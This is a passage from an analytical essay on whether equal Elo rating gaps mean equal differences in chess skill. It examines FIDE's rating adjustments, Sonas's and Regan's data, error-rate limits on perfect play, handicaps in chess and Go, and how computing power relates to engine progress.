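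There is also little sign that anybody asked chess experts to judge the size of gaps in skill. Elo writes that the early rating systems won acceptance because their rankings generally agreed with the personal estimates of knowledgeable players, which tests only whether the systems put players in the right order. Harkness tested his ratings in a similar way in 1952, when he predicted the results of an international tournament in Havana. *The Harkness Rating System* (2017) quotes his forecast of a "photo-finish" between Samuel Reshevsky and Miguel Najdorf, who did tie for first place. The classes don't record expert judgments of the gaps, though strong players may well be good at making them.

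### When officials change the numbers

Officials have also been willing to alter the gaps. FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for players rated between 1000 and 2000, effective on 1 March of that year. The chess statistician Jeff Sonas had proposed it, and ChessBase gives the formula:

increase = 0.40 × (2000 − rating)

The new rating is therefore 800 plus 0.6 times the old one. Players rated 2000 or more kept their ratings.

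| Old rating | New rating | Lead over the row above, before | Lead over the row above, after | Expected score against the row above, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1400 | | | |
| 1200 | 1520 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 1400 | 1640 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 1600 | 1760 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 1800 | 1880 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 2000 | 2000 | 200 | 120 | 67% |
| 2200 | 2200 | 200 | 200 | 76% |

Sonas wanted to compress the lower ratings without changing the order of the players, according to *Chess.com*'s *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players*. About 350,000 people, or 85% of all rated players, were eligible for an increase. The change immediately shrank the gap between two players formerly rated 1600 and 1800 from 200 points to 120, while the gap between 2000 and 2200 stayed at 200.

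FIDE changed the ratings of most of the chess world in a single day to improve their predictions, not because officials had revised their view of how much skill separates people. Sonas had found that FIDE's ratings had become much less accurate, mainly below 2000, and that the decline began well before the pandemic, as Regan explains in the University at Buffalo notes. Compressing the ratings is the right remedy when stronger players score less than the formula predicts. FIDE kept the formula and adjusted players' ratings to fit it better.

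So officials do defend the principle that a given rating difference should predict the same score anywhere on the scale. That counts against treating chess ratings as only a ranking, since a ranking would not have needed correction. But it doesn't favour Elo over its exponential. On the exponential scale, FIDE could have achieved exactly the same effect on the predictions by raising each rating below 100,000 to the power of 0.6 and multiplying by 100.

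Sometimes officials set even that principle aside. Under a long-standing FIDE rule, a lead of more than 400 points counts as 400. Elo's table gives a player with a 600-point lead an expected score of 98%, but the rule lowers it to 92%. With K at 10, a win therefore earns the stronger player 0.8 points instead of 0.2. Since October 2025, FIDE has used the true difference for players rated 2650 or higher (*FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*). The USCF had a similar limit of 350 points in 1961, to stop players from losing points when they beat much weaker opponents.

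Canada's federation went further at the start of 2025. According to the US Chess ratings committee, it gave players two points for every game they had played since 2016, up to a limit modelled on FIDE's adjustment. Two Canadians with the same rating could therefore end up with different ratings because one had played more games. Such measures may be sensible for running a rating system, but they make it hard to treat the official ratings as a considered account of how skill is structured.

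### Decibels and magnitudes

If experts in some field did agree on evenly spaced steps, would that make their scale the natural measure of the thing? We can check this on two scales that Elo compared to chess ratings, decibels for sound and magnitudes for the brightness of stars. Both turn ratios into differences. A sound 10 decibels higher than another has ten times its intensity, and a star one magnitude brighter than another (brighter stars have lower magnitudes) gives us about 2.51 times as much light.

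One could easily make an argument like Felten's about stars. Astronomers sort stars by evenly spaced magnitudes, they know more about stars than anybody else, and they settled on the scale long before any dispute about AI. Yet they don't conclude that magnitude is what brightness really is. When two equally bright stars are too close together to tell apart, their light adds up, so the pair is twice as bright as either star but only about 0.75 magnitudes brighter. Engineers treat sound the same way. Two unrelated machines that each produce 60 decibels produce about 63 together, because their intensities add rather than their decibels.

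If a star loses half its light every month, it fades in a straight line on a graph of magnitudes, by about 0.75 magnitudes a month. An astronomer who wanted to know how much energy the star was giving off would still say its output was falling exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, but the convention of using magnitudes doesn't make the energy fall by equal amounts.

The history of stellar magnitudes includes the kind of discovery that chess lacks. Ancient astronomers sorted the visible stars into six classes by eye. In the nineteenth century, astronomers measured the light and found that each class was brighter than the next by roughly the same ratio, and they defined a difference of five magnitudes as a factor of exactly 100 in brightness. The even spacing was mainly evidence about how human eyes respond to light. If chess masters had sorted players by feel into classes that turned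 out to be 200 Elo points apart, we might similarly have learned more about how masters perceive strength than about strength itself.

These examples don't prove Felten's critics right either. Physicists can use energy as the underlying quantity because they can measure it in other ways and because amounts of it add up. Nobody has shown that an exponentiated chess rating has these properties. Calling Elo "just the logarithm" of skill assumes that it does, just as Felten's argument assumes that equal classes represent equal amounts of skill.

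The chess convention shows that differences in winning chances are useful to know. Players want fair sections and a series of classes to advance through, and a scale on which the same lead always means the same expected score suits both purposes. The convention is also old. Harkness and Elo weren't trying to make computers' progress look slow, so nobody can accuse Felten of inventing a metric to get a straight line. That may be enough to make Elo the starting point and to expect critics to explain what another scale would be for. But the convention is weak evidence that a program gains as much skill in going from 3000 to 3200 as a club player gains in going from 1600 to 1800.

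## Whether equal rating gaps mean equal differences in play

Custom is only a weak reason to favor the Elo scale, but game results might provide a stronger one. If a player gains 100 points, the formula multiplies their odds against every opponent by 1.78, but the increase in their expected score depends on the opponent's rating.

| Opponent | Odds before | Odds after | Expected score before | Expected score after |
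|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points stronger | 0.10 | 0.18 | 9% | 15% |
| Equal at first | 1 | 1.78 | 50% | 64% |
| 400 points weaker | 10 | 17.8 | 91% | 95% |

Real players might not behave this way. A player who learns to finish off won positions might do much better against weak opponents but hardly any better against strong ones, so no single number of rating points would describe the improvement.

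### The test with three players

Suppose A scores 76% against B, and B scores 76% against C, so each pair is 200 points apart. The odds in each pairing are about 3.17 to 1, so A's odds against C should be about 10 to 1, an expected score of 91%. If A scored only 85% against C, that score would correspond to a lead of 301 points instead of 400.

Arpad Elo's original bell curve gives A 92% instead, which is too close to 91% for most tests to detect the difference. The predictions differ more when A plays D, who scores 24% against C. A should take 98.3% of the points from D on the bell curve and 96.9% on the logistic curve, which US Chess now uses in its formula. The choice of curve therefore affects the spacing of the scale. A player who scores 99% is ahead by about 660 points on the bell curve and about 800 on the logistic.

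Elo proposed using four such players to test which curve was right. He calculated that over 100 games between A and D, the scores predicted by the two curves would differ by 1.36 points, while chance alone typically moves the score by 1.3. Over 1,000 games they would differ by 13.6 points, against 4.1 for chance. Because two people's strength would change over that many games, Elo thought the players would have to be composites, assembled from the shorter matches of many people. He didn't have enough games between players so far apart in strength to run the test.

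Elo still came to think the logistic curve was probably better. A player's results come from tournaments of different lengths, which measure strength with different precision, and when such measurements are pooled, large deviations occur more often than the bell curve predicts. The logistic curve is also given by a single equation, so a computer doesn't need a table. In the 1986 second edition of his book, Elo reported that both the US federation and FIDE had programmed their computers with it.

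Elo had also checked the bell curve against 4,795 games from open tournaments in Milwaukee between 1961 and 1964. The lower-rated players' scores differed from the predictions by no more than expected from chance. But only 139 of those games were between players more than 400 points apart, where the curves differ most.

### Expected and actual scores

Jeff Sonas, the statistician behind FIDE's 2024 rating adjustment, used a much larger dataset in *The Elo rating system* (2011), which examined 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Players with a 240-point lead should have scored 80% but scored about 76%, and those with a 180-point lead should have scored 73% but scored about 70%. Throughout the data, favourites did about as well as if their lead had been five-sixths of its official size. When Sonas multiplied every gap by five-sixths and ignored FIDE's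 limit on large gaps, the logistic curve fitted the results very well.

The shortfall did limited damage to the Elo scale. If every gap is too large by the same factor, equal gaps are still equal, just as equal distances stay equal when converted from yards to metres. The curve had the right shape, which matters more because the shape determines whether the gaps add up.

The one exception was games between players who were both rated 2200 or more, where Sonas found that the results followed a straight line. In 2002, after studying only top players, he had recommended replacing Elo's curve with such a line. He later decided that a pool of only strong players was artificial, since nearly all of them had once been weaker. That is a good reason to design a rating system around everybody's games, but it doesn't explain the line. A more likely explanation is that Elo's curve is almost straight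 for gaps of up to about 300 points, and masters who play each other are seldom much further apart.

By 2024 the problem was more serious. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) found that over the previous five years, players with a 200-point lead had scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%. The stretching was also no longer uniform. Between ratings of 1000 and 2000, real differences in performance were only about 60% of the official rating differences, while games among masters came closer to the predictions. A 200-point lead therefore gave a club player a lower expected score than it gave a master, so equal gaps on FIDE's list were no longer equal in the sense Elo intended.

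Sonas blamed the way FIDE calculated first ratings. Newcomers, many of them children, started with ratings that were too low and took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. This is a fault in how ratings were assigned, so odds could still multiply among correctly rated players.

Sonas's own figures suggest that equal rating gaps do mean equal differences in play. Against opponents rated about 1400, players rated near 1000 performed like players rated 1144, and players rated near 2000 performed like players rated 1731. The real gap between the two groups was therefore 587 points, rather than the official 1,000. When Sonas used their results against opponents rated about 1800 instead, the gap was again slightly under 600. We should see this agreement if a given advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor against everyone.

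### Very large gaps and the 400-point rule

FIDE counts a rating lead of more than 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. In games from 2007 to 2010, however, players who led by 700 points or more scored between 98% and 100%, and Sonas saw no good reason to keep the rule. The rule's existence therefore does not by itself show that the formula fails for mismatched players. A reader of his article added that the rule might have widened the spread of ratings, since it gave favourites too many points for their wins.

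Thirteen years later Sonas defended the rule. In 2010 and 2011, players rated 2400 to 2799 scored more than 95% in about 17,000 games against opponents at least 412 points below them. In 2022 and 2023, players in that range scored 92.1%. Favourites with lower ratings had never averaged more than 92% in such games. FIDE limited the rule to one game per tournament in 2022 and lifted that limit in March 2024 on Sonas's advice. The rule now roughly corrected for stretched ratings, so FIDE's keeping it is poor evidence that the favourite's odds stop multiplying once the gap reaches 400 points.

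The latest change, in October 2025, exempted players rated 2650 and above, about 70 people according to FIDE. The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had just gained nine points by winning 11 games out of 11 against players rated no higher than 2250. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) counts FIDE's response as the third change to the rule in three years. FIDE's table now gives these players an expected score of 100% when they lead by more than 735 points, so even one draw in a long run of wins noticeably lowers their rating. Nakamura soon lost 3.4 points for scoring 5.5 out of 6 (*Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10*, 2025). In rapid and blitz chess, which give players much less time, FIDE (2024) went further and stopped rating games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player is above 2600.

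Neither version of the rule matches the results. In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, Friedel (2025) gives Sonas's count of games from January 2022 to April 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points in 199 games, or 96.5%. Sonas thought a limit of 500 or 600 points would have fitted better. But gaps this large are hard to estimate, because a few draws can noticeably change the estimate. On the logistic curve, 192 points out of 199 correspond to a lead of about 575. If three of the favourites' draws had been wins, the figure would have been about 620.

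### Draws, styles and separate pools

The spacing of Elo ratings also depends on counting a draw as half a point. Draws become more common as players get stronger. In Milvang's data they made up 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 and 40% at 2400. In his games between players rated about 2500 and 2300, White scored 78% of the points, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 220. If we ignore draws, as many important nineteenth-century matches did, White's 69 wins for every 13 losses correspond to a lead of about 285. For the same share of the points, more draws make this second figure larger. Rating gaps that are equal under the usual scoring would therefore be wider among masters than among club players if draws were ignored.

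Elo justified the half point for a draw mainly by convention, since tournaments award points and his system predicts points. This is reasonable, but it makes the rating intervals depend partly on a scoring rule that chess didn't have to adopt.

Ratings also can't capture some effects of playing style. Suppose A scores 60% against B, B scores 60% against C, and C scores 60% against A. No set of ratings can reproduce these results. If the three played each other equally often, the formula would rate them the same and predict 50% in every game. Sonas's averages combine thousands of players at each level, so any such cycles would cancel out. His data support equal gaps between typical players at different levels, but not between any three particular people.

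A rating gap also means little between groups that rarely play each other. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (Regan, 2023) estimates that the young Indian player Velpula Sarayu, officially rated 1845, should have been rated about 2398. She had improved during the pandemic, when there were few official games, and nearly all her rated events afterwards were in India. Regan points out that players who score evenly against opponents underrated by 400 points will stay 400 points underrated themselves. The gaps within such a group may be accurate even though every gap between it and the rest of the world is wrong. He found differences of 50 to 100 points between many regions.

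The Swedish ratings used to show straight-line progress in computer chess came largely from games between programs, and in 2003 Sonas questioned whether the high ratings were right. The rating gap between two programs could still be accurate, but we can't infer from it how either would score against people.

### Judging the moves instead of the results

All this evidence supports the exponentiated rating as much as the Elo rating, because both give the same predictions. To favour one of them, we need a measure of chess skill that doesn't depend on who won. Regan and Haworth (2011) developed one in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* by having a chess program judge the moves.

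Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were very close to a chosen rating, such as 2400 or 2500. The program Rybka 3, far stronger than any human, evaluated up to 50 moves in each position, looking 13 half-moves ahead. They left out positions where one side was ahead by more than three pawns. Each rating level supplied at least 5,000 moves, and the largest set had just over 25,000. They recorded how often players chose the move the program rated best, and how much value their moves lost on average, in pawns. The table gives some of the results for 2006 to 2009.

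| Rating | Chose the program's first choice | Average loss per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 1800 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2200 | 48.3% | 0.092 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2600 | 54.2% | 0.064 |

Regan and Haworth called the relationship "fairly smooth", and Regan has since described it as linear. Each 200-point step adds between 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points of agreement, but the gains don't get steadily larger or smaller as ratings rise. The relationship is far from linear on the exponentiated scale, where a player rated 2200 is only a tenth of the way from 1600 to 2600 but has already made about half of the improvement in agreement.

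This is the best evidence so far for Elo's spacing. Rybka's evaluations used neither the players' ratings nor the results of their games, and Arpad Elo fixed his scale decades before anyone could make such a comparison. But the percentage of first-choice moves is itself a metric, and one could rescale it to grow in step with the exponentiated rating instead. The evidence therefore shows only that two measures, built separately and for different purposes, are spaced in nearly the same way.

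When Regan extended the range to ratings from 1000 to 2800, using many more games, the relation between move quality and Elo was clearly curved. Either the quality of moves doesn't rise evenly with Elo, or the lower ratings were wrong. Regan noticed that Sonas's proposal to squeeze the ratings from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 would make the relation nearly straight again. He then tried a more forgiving measure, which counts any of the program's top three moves if it is within half a pawn of the best. By that measure, the bottom of the range should move up to about 1335, close to Sonas's 1400.

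Sonas worked out the correction from game results, without looking at anybody's moves, so the straightness of Regan's graph with the corrected ratings is some evidence for a linear relation. It would not have been evidence if Regan had adjusted the ratings just to straighten the graph. The follow-up, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), written after FIDE had made the correction, is less conclusive. Regan finds support for a linear relation there, but only the games of January 2025 clearly favour it.

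Other measurements don't fit a straight line. *Sliding-Scale Problems* (Regan, 2018) looked at positions with one best move, one reasonable alternative and nothing else worth playing. The share of players who found the best move rose increasingly fast with rating, as if the steepest part of the curve were near 3500, well beyond any human. In such positions, a gain of 200 points improves play more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Regan also remarked that going from 2610 to 2640 seems harder than going from 2210 to 2240. The higher step may be harder to achieve without being a larger improvement in play.

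The method also stops working at the high ratings where it would be most useful for judging progress in AI. Regan's program plays at a strength of about 3100 to 3200 in the limited time it has for each position, and he considers estimates above 3100 unreliable without other evidence. The near-linear relation holds for human players, but nobody has shown that it continues to the ratings of the best machines.

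### Winning odds and skill

Someone could accept all of these results and still deny that rating gaps measure skill. Suppose an engine loses to a grandmaster once in a thousand games, with no draws, and a later version loses once in a million. The later version has gained 1,200 Elo points, the same as the gap between a novice rated 1000 and a master rated 2200. Yet somebody who watched a few hundred games would probably see both versions win every time. If the engine never lost, its rating lead over the grandmaster would have no limit.

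Rating gaps also depend on luck. If organisers decided half of all games, chosen at random, by tossing a coin, the favourites would win less often and the rating gaps would shrink, even though nobody played chess any better or worse. The gaps would widen if organisers reduced luck, for example by counting only the winner of a best-of-three match. The table shows what the logistic formula gives in each case, assuming no draws.

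| Gap in single games | Gap if coins decide half the games | Gap in best-of-three matches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 92 | 308 |
| 400 | 151 | 649 |
| 600 | 177 | 1,023 |

The coins shrink some gaps by a larger factor than others. The first 200 points shrink to 92, the next 200 to 59 and the next 200 to 26, and no gap can exceed 191 points however strong the favourite is. Players who were evenly spaced are therefore unevenly spaced with the coins, although their knowledge of chess hasn't changed.

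Faster chess may show a mild version of this effect. Sonas found that players with a 500-point lead scored about 85% in standard games, 83% in rapid and 82% in blitz, and he attributed the difference to the "chaos" of fast play. But FIDE keeps a separate rating list for each form of the game, so the three figures come from different pairs of players, and ratings may be more spread out on one list than on another.

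The natural reply is that skill in a contest is simply the tendency to win. Elo came close to saying this. He called a player's performance in a single game "an abstraction which cannot be measured objectively", and thought the only valid test of a rating system was how well it predicted scores. Similarly, a reader of Regan's 2023 article objected that human ratings should rely only on human play. Regan's own work gives this view some support, since he admits that his measure penalises enterprising moves that a computer can refute but a human opponent usually won't. A player who likes such moves could win more games while agreeing with the engine less often, and it would be odd to call that player weaker.

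This reply deals well with luck. Chess with coin tosses is a different game, and people differ less in their ability to win it. But it also means that Elo points have no fixed meaning from one game to another. If adding coin tosses shrinks a 200-point gap in chess skill to 92 points, then two programs that each gain 50 points a year, one at chess and the other at a luckier game, haven't necessarily improved by the same amount.

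The engine that loses once in a million games is a harder case. If skill is the tendency to win, that engine has more of it than the one that loses once in a thousand, but how much more depends on how we express the tendency. Its odds of winning are about a thousand times as high, its rating is 1,200 points higher, and its expected score is a tenth of a percentage point higher. A supporter of the exponentiated rating can therefore accept the whole reply and add that the odds are the most direct measure of a tendency to win.

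## Other measures of chess skill: errors, handicaps and computing power

Elo ratings, exponentiated ratings and expected scores all describe the same game results. One can also measure players by the mistakes they make, by the head start they can give an opponent, or by the computing power a machine needs to play as well as they do. Each has its own unit, and the steady improvement of chess programs looks different on each.

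### Counting errors

In any chess position, at least one move leads to the best result the player can still force. In his third post on the Princeton CITP blog, Felten defined a very strong player's error rate as the share of positions in which the player fails to make such a move. An error rate of zero means perfect play, and 10% means twice as many errors as 5%, so this is a ratio scale. Nobody can calculate the error rate for whole games, because chess is solved only for positions with seven pieces or fewer.

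Analysts therefore often use average centipawn loss, the average loss per move that Regan and Haworth recorded, expressed in hundredths of a pawn. Although this also looks like a ratio scale, its values depend on the program that evaluates the moves. The developers of Stockfish, the free program that has dominated engine tournaments in recent years, now define an advantage of 100 centipawns as a 50% chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself. They expect the link between evaluations and results to keep changing as the program improves.

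An average also doesn't show how a player's errors are spread out. Suppose two players each lose 500 centipawns in 50 moves. One loses 10 on every move, while the other plays 49 perfect moves and gives away a rook. The second player will usually do worse. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* credits the programmer Tord Romstad with observing that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves, not the best or average ones.

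In Regan and Haworth's data, average loss falls by about 0.37 centipawns for every 50 Elo points gained between ratings of 1600 and 2600. If that relation continued and a program rated 2600, with an average loss of 6.4 centipawns, gained 50 points a year, its average loss would fall in a straight line and stop at zero after about seventeen and a half years, at a rating near 3480.

### The rating of perfect play

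Felten used the error rate to argue that chess ratings have an upper limit. Suppose Alice errs on 1% of her moves and plays 50 moves per game. She makes half an error per game on average, so at least half of her games contain no errors. In those games she does as well as a perfect opponent would. If best play leads to a draw, she draws them, and if it leads to a win for one colour, she and her opponent split the points if they alternate colours. She therefore scores at least 25% overall, even if she loses all the games in which she errs. That score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, so a perfect player can be rated at most about 190 points above her.

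If her errors are independent of each other, Alice does better than that. The chance of an error-free game is then 0.99^50, or 61%, which is more than half because some of her other games contain several errors. She therefore scores at least 30%, and the gap is at most 145 points. But Felten's rougher figure holds even if the errors aren't independent, because with an average of half an error per game, at most half the games can contain an error.

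| Error rate | Error-free games | Minimum score against a perfect player | Maximum rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 13% | 6% | 463 |
| 2% | 36% | 18% | 261 |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 39% | 78 |
| 0.25% | 88% | 44% | 41 |

A program that halves its error rate every year makes exponential progress in eliminating errors. But halving the rate from 4% to 2% lowers the maximum gap by about 200 points, while halving it from 0.5% to 0.25% lowers the gap by only 37. Exponentiating the ratings doesn't remove the limit, because a finite Elo rating has a finite exponential.

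The argument is sound, but it depends on Alice's error rate against a perfect opponent. Her rate against ordinary opponents may be too low, because a perfect opponent might steer the game towards positions she finds difficult.

Felten cited research by Regan that suggested perfect play would have a rating of about 3600. Such a rating can be estimated by extending the relation between ratings and errors until the errors reach zero, but the result varies a lot with the data and the measure. In *When Data Serves Turkey*, Regan (2016) got at most 3200 when he used the programs Komodo 10 and Stockfish 7 to judge the moves, although both already had published ratings above 3300. In the University at Buffalo notes from 2025, one straight-line fit to average loss puts perfect play at 3193, while a fit to the share of moves that match the program's first choice puts it above 5000. Regan considers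 a 100% match the wrong target, since major programs agree on the best move only about 75% of the time.

Regan also uses an argument like Felten's. He thinks it plausible that the best current programs, with a little randomness added, could score at least 25% against any opponent, including one designed to beat them. In that case no player could be rated above the 3800s, and he suggests 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

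Weaker assumptions give much looser bounds. Suppose a player picks at random from 35 legal moves, only one of which is good enough, and has to do this 40 times. The player has a tiny chance of an error-free game, so perfect play is at most 24,800 points above random play. If the player picks from three sensible moves instead of 35, perfect play is at most about 7,750 points above that player's level. Testers have also extrapolated from how much engines gain from extra thinking time. In *Doubling of time control*, an online discussion from 2016, the contributor Laskos estimated that Komodo would stop gaining from more time, and would draw every game against itself, at a rating of about 3700 to 3800.

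Perfect play may not have a single rating. If chess is a draw, a player who chooses at random among the moves that preserve the draw will never lose from the starting position, but may hardly ever beat a strong program. Another perfect player might set its opponents difficult problems and win many more games. Both players have an error rate of zero, but their ratings against the same opponents would differ.

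### Felten's forecast and the machines since 2018

In January 2018 Felten expected ratings to rise for only a couple more years and then level off. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates successive versions of Stockfish on the same hardware. The column headings give each program's starting time, and the tests add a small increment after every move.

| Stockfish version | Released | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
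|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

With 60 seconds, Stockfish gained 316 points in about the first four years, faster than the historical rate of 50 a year, but only 22 in the nearly four years after that. Progress also slowed at the other two time limits, though less sharply at 8 seconds. The levelling off that Felten predicted came a few years late, partly because Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network for evaluating positions.

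Some of these ratings are above 3600, but that doesn't mean Stockfish has passed Regan's old estimate of perfect play, because rating lists have different reference points. Stockfish's developers say placing it on the human scale is almost impossible, because a human would have to play it long enough to get at least a few draws and wins.

The slowdown also depends on how the games start. From balanced openings, top programs of similar strength now draw almost every game, especially with more thinking time. In *Stockfish Dev vs Stockfish 8 (1 Year anniversary)* (2017), gogamoga estimated that equally strong versions draw 80% of their games. Draws bring ratings closer together. In an example from Stockfish, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but a lead of only about 60 rating points.

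To get more decisive games, testers use openings that already give one side a clear advantage, and they have each program play both sides in a pair of games. Stockfish's *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14, released three years earlier. With 60 seconds per program, the newer version led by 72 rating points from balanced openings and by 164 from unbalanced ones. Even from balanced openings, it won about a hundred times as many pairs as it lost (13,475 to 131, with 22,234 tied), though it took only 60% of the game points.

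The Stockfish project's own announcements show little sign of a slowdown. They report gains over the previous version of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16, 46 for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19, released in 2026. On the Computer Chess Index's 60-second list, however, Stockfish 16, 17 and 18 gained 2, 10 and 10 points.

Stefan Pohl, who runs a rating list based on unbalanced openings, found no measurable difference between programs that start with an advantage and those that start with a disadvantage. He concluded that such openings cause no distortion. He may be right about the order of the programs, but the openings clearly change the size of the gaps between them. The ceiling now visible in balanced games comes partly from the test, because the same programs can still show differences in skill when they start from harder positions.

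### Handicaps

In the mid-nineteenth century, people described a chess player's strength by the handicap he needed against a master. A player is one pawn stronger than another if he can start a pawn down and still score 50%. Handicaps add up if A is one pawn stronger than B, B is one pawn stronger than C, and A is two pawns stronger than C. If handicaps always added up this way, they would form an interval scale with the pawn as its unit.

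A pawn is not worth a fixed number of Elo points. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, fitted a curve to estimates by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and to the results of matches played at odds:

Elo points per pawn = 26.59 × e^(rating/1020)

This gives 71 points at a rating of 1000, 189 at 2000 and 504 at 3000. A beginner who is a pawn ahead will often lose a piece a few moves later, so the extra pawn has little effect on the result. Masters turn such advantages into wins far more reliably.

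Suppose a program climbs from 1900 to 3400 in thirty years, at 50 Elo points a year. If we add up small handicaps along the curve, it gains 2.3 pawns in the first decade, 1.4 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Even if its rating then rose without limit, it would gain at most another 1.4 pawns. Steady progress in Elo therefore slows down when measured in pawns and speeds up when measured in exponentiated ratings. The upper end of the calculation is uncertain because it extends a rough fit well beyond the level of human players.

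Playing with a handicap may also be a partly separate skill. A version of the program Leela built to play without its queen beats strong humans who can easily beat Stockfish when Stockfish plays without its queen. In games without a handicap, Stockfish reliably does better than Leela. The handicap scale can therefore rank programs in a different order from the Elo scale, so the two scales differ by more than a rescaling.

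Go players have used handicaps much more systematically. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and a difference of one amateur rank corresponds to roughly one stone. Ranks go from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades. Labelle collected estimates of how many Elo points a stone is worth.

| Level of play | Elo points per stone | Basis of the estimate |
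|---|---|---|
| Players on the IGS server, typically about 4 kyu | about 50 | The server's ranking rules |
| 30 kyu to 5 kyu on the KGS server | 148 | The server's rating formula |
| 2 dan and above on KGS | 226 | The server's rating formula |
| Professionals | 302 | The effect of White's compensation points on results |
| Near-perfect play, about 13 dan | almost unlimited | Estimates that put perfect play three ranks above top professionals |

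The estimates for weaker players differ by a factor of three, and some of them reflect the assumptions of a server's designers rather than measurements. Labelle himself calls the figure for professionals a bold extrapolation. But a stone clearly seems to be worth more at higher levels. A whole stone would decide every game between two perfect players, so no finite rating gap could match it. Labelle criticises the American Go Association for using a constant value of about 270 points, which he considers far too high for weak players.

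If these figures are roughly right, 300 Elo points could equal six ranks for an ordinary amateur and one for a professional. A program that improved steadily in Elo would rise quickly through the amateur ranks and then seem to slow down, even though each year's version had the same advantage over the last.

### Computing power

Thinking time can also serve as a handicap between chess programs. Stockfish's developers measure how much longer an older version must think to match a newer one. Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as Stockfish 17 when the newer version had 10 seconds, and about sixteen times as long when it had 60 seconds. The second figure seems to be an extrapolation, because the published tests stop at eight times, with Stockfish 17 still ahead.

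From balanced openings, however, the newer version's Elo lead fell from 108 points at the shorter time limit to 72 at the longer one. With more time, then, its advantage shrinks on this measure but grows on the other. Rescaling the Elo gap can't make the two measures agree, because any increasing function of the gap would still put 108 above 72.

Computing power is a ratio scale because amounts of computation have a true zero and can be added. But the Elo gain from a given increase in computing power varies. In one test, Stockfish gained 218 points when its thinking time was increased eightfold from 60 seconds, or 73 points per doubling. Two other matches suggest that an eightfold increase from 10 seconds adds about 393 points, or 131 per doubling. The gain from searching one half-move deeper also shrinks, from 191 points between depths 7 and 8 to 52 between depths 17 and 18.

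Thirty years of progress at 50 points a year adds up to 1,500 points. At 73 points per doubling, that gain is equivalent to about 1.5 million times as much computing power, or growth of 61% a year. At 131 points per doubling, it is equivalent to 2,800 times as much, or growth of 30% a year. The growth is exponential in both cases, but there is no single correct rate.

Programs that learn from their own games show a more regular relation with computing power. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained programs of the AlphaZero type on two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They varied the size of the neural networks and the amount of training, and worked out Elo ratings from matches among 1,326 trained players for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of the resources, so the exponentiated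 rating follows a power law:

exponentiated rating ∝ (network size)^0.88

exponentiated rating ∝ (training computation)^0.55

In Connect Four, doubling the network size multiplies the exponentiated rating by 1.84, a gain of 106 Elo points, if the networks have enough training. Doubling the training computation multiplies it by 1.46, a gain of 66 points, if the network size suits the computing budget. The player trained with twice the computation should then take 59% of the points from the other. The values for Pentago are almost identical.

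The exponentiated rating is a simple power of a physical quantity, computing power, but this doesn't clearly favour it as a scale, because the exponent varies between games. If the exponent were 1, the exponentiated rating would be proportional to computing power. Andy Jones suggested almost exactly that for the game of Hex in 2021, having noticed that a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two-thirds of their games. But Neumann and Gros calculate an exponent of about 1.3 from the same Hex data. A scale proportional to computation would therefore have to differ between games, using 10^(R/220) for Connect Four and 10^(R/520) for Hex instead of 10^(R/400).

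In Connect Four, the power law held until the programs came within 10 Elo points of a solver that plays perfectly, and then their ratings levelled off. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that larger networks sometimes played worse in checkers and in Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around a board. Ranking these players by network size would therefore put them in the wrong order. In Oware, programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the larger networks were still short of perfect play. They had become better at common but strategically unimportant positions late in the game, and worse at important early ones.

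Computing power is also the wrong unit for testing Felten's claim of diminishing returns. If we define skill as the computing power needed to reach it, doubling the computing power always doubles the skill, so diminishing returns can't occur. Computing power may still be a good unit for comparing algorithms.

The choice of output measure also affects whether faster growth in computing power gives a lasting lead. Suppose one developer doubles its computing power every year and another every two years, and each doubling is worth 66 Elo points. On the Elo scale, which has no upper limit, the first developer's lead grows by 33 points a year forever. But both programs will eventually beat the human world champion in practically every game, so the difference between their expected scores against the champion disappears. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that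 such a gap always closes in the long run on a measure with an upper limit. They point out that any cheap smartphone can now defeat a world champion, so somebody who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a stronger program.

### From the median player to Magnus Carlsen

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are much closer to each other in intelligence than either is to animals. On that view, a machine might pass through the whole human range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is substantial, partly on evidence from games. Its chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to get from 1300 to 2800.

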